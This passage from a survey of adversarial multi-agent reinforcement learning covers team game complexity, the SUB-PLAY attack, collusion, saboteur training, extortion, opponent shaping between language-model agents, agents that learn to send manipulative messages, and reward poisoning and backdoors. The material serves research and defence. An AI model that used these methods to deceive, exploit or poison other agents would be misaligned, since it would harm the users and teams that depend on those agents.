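An adversarial team Markov game extends the same contest to environments with states. A team of $n$ agents with a shared reward faces one adversary, and all the rewards add up to zero at every step. Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, gave the first algorithm that finds approximate Nash equilibria in these games in polynomial time. It repeats two steps:

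1. Each team member adjusts its own policy slightly to improve the team's return, without consulting the others.
2. The adversary switches to a best response to the team's new policies.

After enough rounds, the algorithm calculates an equilibrium policy for the adversary by solving a linear program. The running time depends on the total number of individual actions, added up across agents, rather than the number of joint actions. A team of ten agents with five actions each has 50 individual actions but almost ten million joint actions.

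This algorithm needs a full description of the game, including its rewards and transition probabilities. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removed this requirement. Each agent learns from the states it visits and the rewards it receives, and the number of samples grows only polynomially. The agents hardly need to communicate, but they must take turns updating their policies.

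An equilibrium of this kind gives the team a guarantee against any single adversary, because the current adversary's policy is already close to a best response and no other could push the team's return much lower. But the guaranteed return may be poor, because the algorithm stops when no member can improve the result alone. In the game with three boxes, it could stop at an equilibrium that guarantees the team nothing. Finding the best equilibrium for the team is NP-hard.

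Computing an equilibrium to high precision is also difficult. The running time is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the most that any agent could still gain by changing its policy alone. Each extra decimal digit of precision makes $1/\epsilon$ ten times larger. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that computing equilibria to very high precision is complete for a class of problems called CLS, even with two teammates against one adversary and a single round of play. This means that an efficient method for this problem would solve every problem in the class efficiently, and nobody knows such a method.

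Adding a second opponent makes the problem hard to solve even to moderate precision. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that with two players on each team, the problem is complete for PPAD, a larger complexity class whose hardest problems include finding Nash equilibria in general-sum games.

| Contest | Moderate precision | Very high precision |
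|---|---|---|
| One against one | Efficient | Efficient |
| Team against one | Efficient | CLS-complete |
| Team against team, at least two on each side | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

These are worst-case results about one-round games, so a particular team game may still be easy to solve. For example, *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) presents efficient approximation methods for a class of games in which a team faces several adversaries. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether contests between small teams remain hard if a fixed, coarse error is acceptable.

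A team that finds a Nash equilibrium has a weaker guarantee against another team than against a single adversary, because the equilibrium only rules out gains by one player acting alone, and an opposing team can change several policies at once. Suppose two opponents can rob a vault by turning two keys at the same time, and the defenders leave it unguarded. If neither opponent turns a key, this is a Nash equilibrium, since one key alone achieves nothing and the defenders would gain nothing by standing guard. But the opponents can still rob the vault by turning both keys together.

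### An attack by an opposing team

*SUB-PLAY* shows that an opposing team that sees only part of the game can still exploit trained agents. In its main test environment, a team of two or three predators tries to catch faster prey. The predators are the victims, and they see everything and follow fixed policies. The attacker controls one to four prey and can practise against the predators, but cannot look inside their networks. Depending on the test, the prey either lose sight of individual predators at random or see only within a certain distance.

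A prey that can see all three predators needs to act differently from one that sees none. The attack therefore trains a separate policy for each number of visible predators, so three predators require four policies. Some of these situations are rare. In one test, the prey saw no predators only 4% of the time, compared with 65% for all three. The attack makes up for the missing experience by sharing training data between policies, mostly those for similar situations. In a real contest, each prey counts the predators it can see and uses the matching policy.

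The attack reduced the predators' performance to about 52% of the baseline when predators disappeared from view at random, and to 56% when distance limited the view. In a second environment, where agents could hide in a forest, performance fell to 59%. But the baseline opponents were very simple, since they moved at a fixed speed in a fixed direction until they hit something. The following results for two prey and three predators, with each predator hidden a quarter of the time, allow a better comparison:

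| Prey's training | Episodes with a catch | Collisions with predators per episode |
|---|---:|---:|
| None, simple movement rule | 90% | 12.6 |
| Self-play | 92% | 14.3 |
| Earlier attack method, adapted to teams | 78% | 7.8 |
| *SUB-PLAY* | 58% | 3.1 |

The prey typically fled to the edge of the map at top speed and stayed there. This might simply be good play, but a further test suggests that they had adapted to these particular predators. Against weaker predators with hand-written rules, the attacking prey were caught in 31% of episodes, slightly more than the 26% for prey with the simple movement rule. The experiments don't show whether the attack broke the predators' cooperation or only made each predator chase badly.

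The prey's attack still worked when they could not see any predators, and the predators caught them in only 64% of episodes. Even with the more demanding of two learning methods, the attack took an average of 46 minutes to train, compared with 32 hours for the predators.

The researchers tried three defences, and none solved the problem. The attack still worked after five rounds of retraining against it, and small updates to the predators' policies helped only a little. Switching between several predator policies made almost no difference if the attacker could practise against all of them. If it could practise against only a third of them, the attack became up to 43% less effective, although it became slightly more effective in a few settings. Replacing policies regularly therefore gives a team some protection, provided that attackers can't practise against the new ones first.

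*SUB-PLAY* argues that deployed teams must be exploitable because computing an equilibrium is so hard. This conclusion is too strong, since an equilibrium that is hard to compute in the worst case may be easy to compute for a particular game. The measured drop in the predators' performance is better evidence that they were exploitable.

### Collusion as a hidden team

In games with three or more players, opponents can secretly form a team. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of the others. If all three choices match, nobody pays.

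A player who chooses at random gains 1 whenever the other two differ, because it always sides with one of them. If the other two match, it agrees with them half the time and loses 2 the other half, an average loss of 1. If the others match in a fraction $m$ of the rounds, its average payoff is therefore

$$(1-m) - m = 1 - 2m.$$

Two players who toss separate coins match half the time, so the third player breaks even. If they secretly follow the same coin, they always match ($m = 1$) and the third player loses 1 per round. The third player can't avoid this loss by playing better, because any choice matches the secret coin only half the time.

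Random play by all three players is a Nash equilibrium with a payoff of 0, but a player who keeps playing randomly is not guaranteed that payoff. The equilibrium protects the player if either opponent changes policy alone, but not if both change together. An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game avoids this problem because the only opponent has no one to collude with.

The colluders depend on secrecy as much as the teammates did in the first coin game. If the third player can see their coin, it copies the coin and breaks even, so here eavesdropping protects the honest player. If the colluders always choose heads, the third player soon learns to do the same and again breaks even. Matching choices don't prove the players had a plan, because two copies of the same program with the same random seed would also match every time.

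Multiplayer poker is the standard real example of collusion. Farina describes colluding players who agree on tactics before the game and can then communicate only through their public bets. If they also secretly share their cards, they can play as one player with two hands, and each knows two more cards that the others cannot hold. *SUB-PLAY* warns that attackers could earn illegal profits online by exploiting programs for Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players openly team up against a third. In ordinary poker the alliance is hidden, so the victim must also work out that it is facing a team.

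Hidden alliances are part of the rules in hidden-role games, where players don't know who is on their side. Anagnostides and colleagues cite 2023 work by Carminati and colleagues that used cryptographic tools to solve such games.

### Training against hidden saboteurs

A hidden team can also form inside a group that is supposed to cooperate. In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), Phan, Gabor and colleagues trained agents for this situation in a simulated factory. Each agent must complete four tasks at machines and then leave through an exit. The agents travel on conveyor belts, where they can block one another.

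The researchers trained a loyal version of each agent, the protagonist, and a hostile version, the antagonist, which received the negative of the team's reward. In each episode, antagonists replaced a fixed share of the agents, chosen at random. The antagonists knew which agents were hostile, but the protagonists did not. When four of eight agents are antagonists, there are 70 possible groups of antagonists, but this scheme needs only 16 policies, two for each agent.

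Teams trained without antagonists never got more than half of the remaining protagonists through the factory when antagonists made up at least three quarters of the agents. Training with a large share of antagonists helped considerably. With eight agents, one method that did this got more than 60% of the protagonists through even when at least half of the agents were antagonists. But agents trained this way became cautious and tended to avoid everyone, so in the larger factory they did worse when paired with partners from ordinary cooperative training.

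Phan and colleagues also used the antagonists to test teams that had trained separately. Averaged over several kinds of team, the most effective antagonists kept 67% of protagonists in groups of four from finishing, and 71% in groups of eight. The researchers call this percentage the chance of detecting a flaw, but protagonists may also fail because the task is difficult. In groups of eight, agents that moved at random prevented more than half of the protagonists from finishing, and one type of team completed nothing even without antagonists.

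Training with a fixed share of antagonists prepares a team for a particular number of them, but nobody knows that number in advance. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, therefore drew a new share at random for each phase of training. They tested the resulting teams in the factory and in a predator-prey game, with new partners and with antagonists from separate training runs. In three of the four settings, the teams' worst results were clearly better than those of teams trained by other methods. In the fourth, the smallest predator-prey game, some ordinary methods did about as well. The teams also cooperated slightly less well with loyal new partners in three settings.

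Training each protagonist as the only loyal agent, the most extreme case, worked badly. The protagonist improved quickly at first, but its performance declined as the antagonists learned to obstruct it. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more recent method, MARTA, which is designed to be added to existing training algorithms and prepares teams for severe malfunctions under an adversary with a limited budget.

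In the 2021 factory tests, larger teams were not necessarily safer, even though they had more members who could take over from a saboteur. The worst results of ordinary cooperative methods were much poorer with sixteen agents than with four.

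## Who is an attacker when interests only partly conflict?

In a mixed-motive game, an agent can gain by harming another agent, but it often needs that agent's cooperation too. For example, a shop that cheats its customers too much will lose them. Some harmful agents therefore want their victim to do fairly well, while others are indifferent or want it to fail. A defence that stops one kind may do nothing against another.

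### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent is tempted to act selfishly, although everyone would be better off if nobody did. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Researchers call its payoffs $T = 5$ (temptation, for a lone defector), $R = 3$ (reward, for mutual cooperation), $P = 1$ (punishment, for mutual defection) and $S = 0$ (sucker's payoff, for a lone cooperator). The game is a dilemma because

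$$T > R > P > S \quad\text{and}\quad 2R > T + S.$$

The second condition means that two players can't do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Taking turns would earn each of them only 2.5 per round on average.

Defecting is always best in a single round, but cooperating can earn more if the players meet repeatedly. A player using the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, someone who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while someone who always cooperates earns 3 in every round.

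Most environments have no single action called "cooperate", so in the sequential social dilemmas of Leibo and colleagues, the choice is between whole policies. *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (Fujimoto and Pedersen, 2021), a preliminary draft, restates the definition, which uses a cooperative policy $\pi^C$, a defecting policy $\pi^D$, and the expected return of each pairing from a state $s$. For example, $R(s)$ is the return when both players follow $\pi^C$, and $T(s)$ is the return of a player who follows $\pi^D$ while the other follows $\pi^C$. The Markov game contains a dilemma if these returns satisfy the same kind of inequalities as the payoffs above.

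In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Suppose both colours are equally common, two agents who want the same coin are equally likely to get it, and travel time doesn't matter. Two agents that collect only their own colour then average 0.5 points each per coin, and two that collect every coin they can average 0. If a greedy agent is paired with a cooperative one, the greedy agent averages 0.75 and its partner loses 0.25. These four results rank in the same order as the standard prisoner's dilemma rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

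### Four kinds of harmful agent

A free rider benefits from the others' cooperation without contributing, and the harm is a side effect. An exploiter wants its victim to keep cooperating on unequal terms, so it has to leave the victim some reason to continue. A spiteful agent gives up some of its own reward to make the victim lose. A fourth kind of agent threatens harm to win a concession, but would rather not carry out the threat.

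In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a free rider and a spiteful agent look exactly alike, because defecting raises the defector's payoff and lowers the other player's. They come apart in repeated play:

| Agent | What it does against tit-for-tat | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Free rider | Learns to cooperate, since defecting soon earns 1 instead of 3 | Partners that cooperate only with cooperators |
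| Exploiter | Cooperates too, since tit-for-tat never leaves it far ahead | A victim that turns down unequal terms |
| Spiteful agent | Defects, accepting 1 per round to hold its partner to 1 | Limits on the harm it can do, since it already accepts the cost of retaliation |
| Threatening agent | Defects until it gets more than an equal share, or gives up | A victim that it expects to refuse |

The selfish attacker from the three-action example corresponds roughly to the free rider, and the destructive attacker to an extremely spiteful agent. Exploiters and threatening agents are also selfish, but they work by influencing what the victim will do later. A successful threat is also hard to find in a record of the game, because if the victim gives in at once, the record shows no harm and the victim just looks surprisingly generous.

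### How to extort a fixed share

A player can exploit another with a very simple rule, as Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered. Their extortioner, X, remembers only the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. If $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the two players' average scores over a long game, X can choose its probabilities so that

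$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1),$$

whatever the other player, Y, does. The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, so X's gain over mutual defection is always $\chi$ times Y's. The number $\chi$ is the extortion factor.

For $\chi = 3$, one such strategy looks like this:

| Previous round | Payoffs of X and Y | X's gain minus 3 times Y's gain | X cooperates next with probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
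| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 0, 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

X's probability of cooperating, shown in the last column, is a starting value plus 1/26 of the entry in the third column. The starting value is 1 if X cooperated in the previous round and 0 if it defected. For instance, 11/13 is 4/26 less than 1.

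The enforced relation follows from this. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that avoids the determinants used in the original. X's probability of cooperating stays between 0 and 1, so its changes must average zero over a long game. The third column is 26 times these changes, so it also averages zero, which means that X's average gain is three times Y's. The argument holds whatever strategy Y uses. Press and Dyson also prove that Y cannot escape this relation by remembering more of the game than X does.

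If Y always defects, both players earn 1. If Y cooperates at random half the time, X earns 2.56 and Y earns 1.52. If Y always cooperates, X earns 3.73 and Y earns 1.91, the most Y can get. A learner that tries to raise its own score will therefore move towards full cooperation and give X more than the 3 points it would earn from mutual cooperation. X can demand only so much, because as $\chi$ grows, Y's best score falls towards 1 and Y has less and less reason to cooperate.

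X's strategy exploits a naive learner, but Press and Dyson add that the game changes if Y understands what X is doing. The strategy then amounts to a threat, and the game resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Y may refuse to cooperate in the hope that X will lower its factor. This works only if X is still paying attention. If X has fixed its strategy and stopped watching, refusing only lowers Y's score.

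### When extortion fails

An extortioner does badly against another extortioner. It never cooperates after both players have defected, so two extortioners eventually get stuck in mutual defection and earn 1 each per round. Extortioners meet each other more often as extortion spreads. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, conclude that extortion cannot be stable in an evolving population.

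Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations give the same result for populations of more than about ten players. In smaller populations, outscoring one's opponent matters more than scoring well, and extortioners survive. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that evolution instead favours "generous" strategies. A generous player also enforces a linear relation between the two players' scores, but measures both scores against the payoff for mutual cooperation and takes the larger share of any loss relative to it.

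Extortion can last if the two sides belong to separate populations and one of them adapts more slowly. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled hosts and the microbes that live in them. The microbes adapted quickly and gained at first, but the slower hosts then turned to extortion and ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. Earlier sections showed that a victim with a frozen policy is an easy target for an attacker that learns. When the victim is the one learning, an attacker that keeps to its policy can train it to give in.

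People often refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing it was one. The students cooperated 34% of the time with extortionate programs and 68% of the time with generous ones, although both kinds rewarded cooperation equally strongly. The extortionate programs always beat their human opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Against the harsher extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

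The refusal seems to depend on whom people think they are playing. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether the students knew that they faced a computer. Among those who knew and played 500 rounds, the extortioner earned 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner's average rose to 3.13, more than a player earns from mutual cooperation. It did not outperform the generous program in any other condition. People probably mind unfairness less from a machine and need time to learn that cooperating raises their own score. An artificial learner that maximises only its own score has no sense of fairness that would make it resist extortion.

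A designer could build the refusal in. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, look for "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. Generous strategies are one example. Suppose that Y enforces

$$s_Y - 3 = 2\,(s_X - 3),$$

so that Y always falls twice as far short of the cooperative score as X does. Two linear relations now hold at once, and together they determine both scores. An extortioner with factor 3 earns 2.2 and Y earns 1.4. With factor 2, the extortioner earns 2.33, and as its factor approaches 1, its score approaches 3. An extortioner that adjusts its factor to earn more will therefore end up offering fair terms. Y pays for this in the meantime, since giving in to factor 3 would have earned it 1.91. If the extortioner never adapts, Y pays forever.

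Outside rewards and unequal power weaken resistance to extortion. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, a 2019 experiment between people, some players could win a €10 bonus for outdoing their partner. Their partners punished extortion by defecting, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative, because the bonus made up for the points they lost. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one member of each group could replace a partner from time to time. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents per round, the others with the same power earned 22.1, and the extortioners' partners earned 16.1. The possibility of replacement worked as a threat even when nobody mentioned it.

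### Steering how another agent learns

Press and Dyson's extortioner chooses its strategy in advance. An agent can also learn to influence the way another agent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. The first such method for reinforcement learning was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced. An ordinary learner improves its return $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ while treating the other agent's policy parameters $\theta^2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead improves

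$$V^1(\theta^1,\; \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

where $\Delta\theta^2$ is the step that the other agent is about to take to improve its own return, and $\eta$ is its learning rate. This step depends on $\theta^1$, so the LOLA agent can change its own policy to push the other agent's learning in a useful direction.

A small example shows the effect. Foerster and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with penalties: both players lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and a lone cooperator loses 3. Suppose that agent 2 cooperates with probability $q$ in each round. Agent 1 answers cooperation with cooperation with probability $r$, and answers defection with defection. Their average payoffs are

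$$V^1 = -2 + (2 - r)\,q, \qquad V^2 = -2 + (2r - 1)\,q.$$

If agent 1 is an ordinary learner, it lowers $r$, because repaying cooperation costs it something. Once $r$ is below one half, agent 2 gains by lowering $q$, and both end up defecting. LOLA adds another term to agent 1's update:

$$\eta\,\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial q}\,\frac{\partial^2 V^2}{\partial r\,\partial q} = 2\eta\,(2 - r).$$

The first of the two derivatives measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 cooperates more. The second measures how much a higher $r$ strengthens agent 2's incentive to cooperate. Their product is positive, so LOLA pushes agent 1 towards repaying cooperation. If $\eta$ is large enough, this push outweighs the reward agent 1 gives up by doing so, and agent 1 moves towards tit-for-tat.

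An exploiter would stop earlier, for example at $r = 0.6$. Agent 2 then still does best by always cooperating, but it loses 1.8 per round while agent 1 loses 0.6. Compared with mutual defection, agent 1 gains 1.4 and agent 2 gains 0.2, so this is an extortion strategy with factor 7. Whether shaping produces fair cooperation or extortion depends on how far ahead the shaper looks and how the other agent responds.

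In the experiments, two ordinary learners each lost an average of 1.98 per round, close to the result of mutual defection, while two LOLA agents each lost 1.06. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, it lost 1.28 and the learner lost 1.54. The LOLA agent did better than the learner, but the learner also did better than it would have against another ordinary learner. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

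LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and assumes the other agent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) notes that two LOLA agents are therefore wrong about each other, since each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that this mistake can drive them away from stable outcomes they had already reached, and corrects the method. LOLA's basic version also needs to read the other agent's parameters. When Foerster and colleagues' agents had to estimate these from behaviour, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%.

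Later methods don't need such access. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping (2022), the shaper treats many rounds of the other agent's learning as one long game. It improves its policy based on its own total reward across several of the other agent's updates, so it can accept losses now for a more useful opponent later. SHAPER, a 2024 successor, does this with a single recurrent network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

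### Language models that shape each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this idea to language models. Two copies of a small model played games of 20 rounds, choosing each move by producing a single word or letter. One copy, the ordinary learner, saw only the previous round and updated its weights after every game. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of all earlier outcomes and updated its weights only after the learner had done so five times.

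| Repeated game | Two ordinary learners, average score each | Shaper | Shaped learner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and the stag is worth more. The payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma differ from Press and Dyson's, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But mutual defection earns 1 in both games, and the shaped learner's final score was far below 1.

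This is worse for the learner than extortion, because an extorted player earns more by cooperating than by defecting, whereas this learner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. The shaper first cooperated often, then cut back sharply, and later reduced its cooperation slowly enough that the learner kept cooperating. The learner in matching pennies could also have broken even by choosing at random. Giving one player the richer record of past moves did not produce these results on its own, so the shaper's advantage came from training across the learner's updates.

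In the stag hunt, the shaper made both players better off, because ordinary learners mostly hunted hares instead of the more valuable stag. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's score rose from 1.00 to 2.86. The same technique can harm a learner or help it, depending on what the shaper is rewarded for. The experiments used a model with about two billion parameters that could not discuss its moves. Stronger models that negotiate in words might be better at both shaping and resisting it.

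### Attacking agents that have learned to cooperate

Work on adversarial policies covers mixed-motive games only partly. Guo and colleagues dropped the zero-sum assumption in 2021 and trained attackers to maximise their lead over the victim. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) also lets each player have its own reward function, and adds an imitator that learns to copy the victim. The attacker uses the imitator's predictions to anticipate the victim's moves in situations the attacker has rarely seen. In four simulated robot contests, this attack won or drew significantly more often than earlier ones, and victims that trained against it also resisted the other attacks better. But one robot's win in these contests is nearly always the other's defeat, so we can learn little from them about attackers that need their victim's cooperation.

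Such an attacker can exploit communication. In a zero-sum game, a sensible player ignores its opponent's claims, and in a fully cooperative team nobody has a reason to lie. When interests partly agree, messages are useful often enough that agents listen, which makes lying worthwhile. Suppose a robot has to choose between two areas, only one of which still needs searching, and another robot knows which. The first robot would be right half the time by guessing, so it does better to believe the other robot as long as more than half of the messages are true. The other robot can therefore lie nearly half the time and still be believed.

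Jan Blumenkamp and Amanda Prorok showed in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that agents can learn to lie in this way. Their agents explored an area or planned paths, and shared information through a learned communication channel. One agent pursued only its own reward while the others worked for the team, and it learned to send highly manipulative messages that helped it do much better than they did. It received no reward for deceiving the others or lowering their return, but misleading them left more reward for itself.

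An outsider may also try to stop agents in a dilemma from cooperating. Fujimoto and Pedersen propose an attacker that earns a reward whenever its victims fail to cooperate, and that slightly alters their networks to make them defect. They did not test this attack. Their experiment disturbed the beliefs of two agents in a trading game, and the agents learned to trade less successfully. That game contains no dilemma, because the agents share a reward.

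Tit-for-tat shows why the proposal is plausible. Suppose two players are cooperating when an outsider makes one of them misread a move as a defection. That player retaliates in the next round, the other retaliates in the round after, and they keep alternating. Each now earns 2.5 per round instead of 3. If the outsider also makes the retaliating player misread its partner's cooperation, both defect from then on and earn 1. Two misreadings are enough to end cooperation permanently because the players retaliate against every defection, which is also how they deter free riders. Players that sometimes forgive a defection would return to cooperating, but free riders could exploit them more.

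### Is selfish play an attack?

Researchers use the words "adversary" and "opponent" very differently. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) calls the other player an "adversary" even in the stag hunt, where the same outcome is best for both players. Learning to predict this adversary helped the two players reach that outcome sooner. Bui and colleagues formally define the adversary's goal as maximising its own reward, which would make almost every reinforcement learner an adversary. Foerster and colleagues say "opponent" only for convenience, and hope that self-interested agents will learn to cooperate.

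There are good reasons to define attackers broadly enough to include selfish agents. A victim loses the same amount whether the other agent is greedy or malicious, and it usually can't observe the motive. A selfish agent may do more damage over time than a spiteful one, because it benefits from the harm and so has a reason to continue. Calling its behaviour an attack also reminds developers to test for it. The lying agent in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment was only selfish, but a team would still need protection from it.

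On the other side, a definition that covers all selfish play excludes almost nothing, and would count a driver who takes the last parking space as an attacker. The label can also lead to the wrong defence. Designers can often get a selfish agent to cooperate by changing its incentives, but if they treat it as an enemy, they shut it out or prepare for the worst, and both sides lose the gains from cooperation. On this view, designers should expect selfish play from agents with separate rewards, and it is wrongful only when it breaks a rule that the agents or their owners have accepted. For example, a car that pulls into a gap ahead of another is competing for space, but one that runs a red light breaks a rule that other drivers rely on.

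Rules alone don't settle the matter either, since they are often incomplete, and adversarial policies do all their damage with legal moves. It helps to ask what the victim would have earned otherwise:

| Case | Victim's score | What it could guarantee by always defecting | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full cooperation with Press and Dyson's extortioner, factor 3 | 1.91 | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary learner against LOLA | −1.54 | −2 | −1 |
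| Language model against the shaper | 0.10 | 1 | About 3 |

All three victims did worse than under mutual cooperation, so all three were harmed if cooperation is the standard. Only the language model did worse than it could have done by ignoring the other player, which makes its case the easiest to call an attack. The learner that met LOLA did better than with another ordinary learner, so "attack" seems a poor word for that case. Extortion lies in between, and whether it counts as an attack depends on whether the players had any claim to equal shares. Deception is a separate reason to call something an attack, even if the victim scores decently, because the victim never had the chance to refuse.

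### Agreements that survive colluders and unknown members

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern, 2006) distinguishes members whose interests are known from members who might want anything, a related distinction that doesn't depend on the word "attacker". Incentives can keep the first group to an agreement, but the agreement itself has to limit the damage the second group can do.

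A set of policies $\pi$ that all members are supposed to follow is $k$-resilient if no group of up to $k$ members can change its policies together so that even one of them gains. A Nash equilibrium is the case $k = 1$. Random play in the three-player coin game from the previous section is a Nash equilibrium but is not 2-resilient, because two players gain by secretly matching their choices.

The set of policies is $t$-immune if no group $T$ of up to $t$ members can lower anyone else's return, whatever it does:

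$$V^i(\pi^{-T}, \hat\pi^{T}) \ge V^i(\pi) \quad\text{for every } i \text{ outside } T.$$

Here $\hat\pi^T$ denotes any policies the group might follow, and $\pi^{-T}$ denotes the agreed policies of the other agents. A $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium is $t$-immune, and no group of up to $k$ colluders has a reason to deviate from it, even while up to $t$ others behave arbitrarily.

For example, suppose seven robots measure the same distance, report it to each other and act on the median. If all of them measure correctly, any three can report whatever they like without changing the median. So if colluders and unknown members together number at most three, the colluders gain nothing by lying and the unknown members do no damage. If the robots used the average instead, a single false report could shift the result as far as its sender wished.

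Social dilemmas rarely allow such protection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a partner that always defects can limit any player's payoff to 1 per round. An agreement that gives a player more than 1 is therefore not immune to even one player with unknown motives. Mutual defection is immune, but it isn't 2-resilient, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. The "collusion" that resilience rules out here is the cooperation a designer would want. Players who want the benefits of cooperation have to accept some risk from a partner with unknown motives.

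Robust equilibria are easier to reach with a mediator, a trusted party that collects everyone's information and privately recommends actions. Abraham and colleagues studied when members can replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. With $n$ members, their general method requires

$$n > 3k + 3t,$$

so a group of ten can tolerate three colluders and unknown members in total. It works without knowledge of the members' payoffs, provided that the original agreement with the mediator was already robust. A weaker condition, $n > 2k + 3t$, is enough if the designer knows the payoffs and the others can punish deviations severely enough.

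To check that the original agreement is $k$-resilient, however, the designer has to know what the possible colluders want. A free rider with a known reward function can count towards $k$. A spiteful agent should count towards $t$, and so should an apparently selfish agent whose owner has a hidden stake in someone else's failure. If the designer counts such an agent towards $k$ instead, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply to the system.

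## Can an attacker change the rewards themselves?

An attacker with access to training can change the rewards that agents learn from, and so lead them to policies they would not otherwise have learned. This alters the policies, whereas attacks on trained teams leave them intact and feed them false information. Agents that stop learning keep the altered policies after the attacker has gone.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What it must control |
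|---|---|---|
| Poisoned rewards | The rewards that agents receive, or the rewards in a recorded dataset | The reward signal during training, or the stored data |
| Poisoned actions | The actions that the environment carries out during training | The link between the agents and the environment |
| Backdoor | A policy's response to a particular trigger, while its normal behaviour stays almost the same | Some part of the training, and later a way to produce the trigger |

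### Turning teammates into rivals

Suppose two agents each choose L or R. Both receive 4 if both choose L, 2 if both choose R, and 0 otherwise. An attacker now raises each agent's reward for playing R against L from 0 to 5:

| Agent's choice | Reward if partner plays L | Reward if partner plays R |
|---|---:|---:|
| L | 4 | 0 |
| R | 5 (originally 0) | 2 |

R is now the better choice whatever the partner does, since it earns 5 instead of 4 against L, and 2 instead of 0 against R. Both agents settle on (R, R) and earn 2 each, half of the 4 they would each get at (L, L). The attacker left the reward for (R, R) unchanged, so once the agents settle there, it no longer alters any rewards. The new rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 0 form a prisoner's dilemma, so the attacker has turned a fully cooperative game into a social dilemma.

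*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the theory behind this trick. In its setup, an outside party cannot change the rules of a game but can promise the players extra payments for certain outcomes. The party assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies, meaning strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. A $k$-implementation is a set of promises that leads such players to the desired outcome and costs the outside party at most $k$.

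In their example, two agents choose between a fast service provider worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and each gets half the value if they choose the same one. The outside party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 then always prefers the fast provider and agent 2 the slow one, so the outside party never has to pay. An outside party can use the same method to help the players or harm them.

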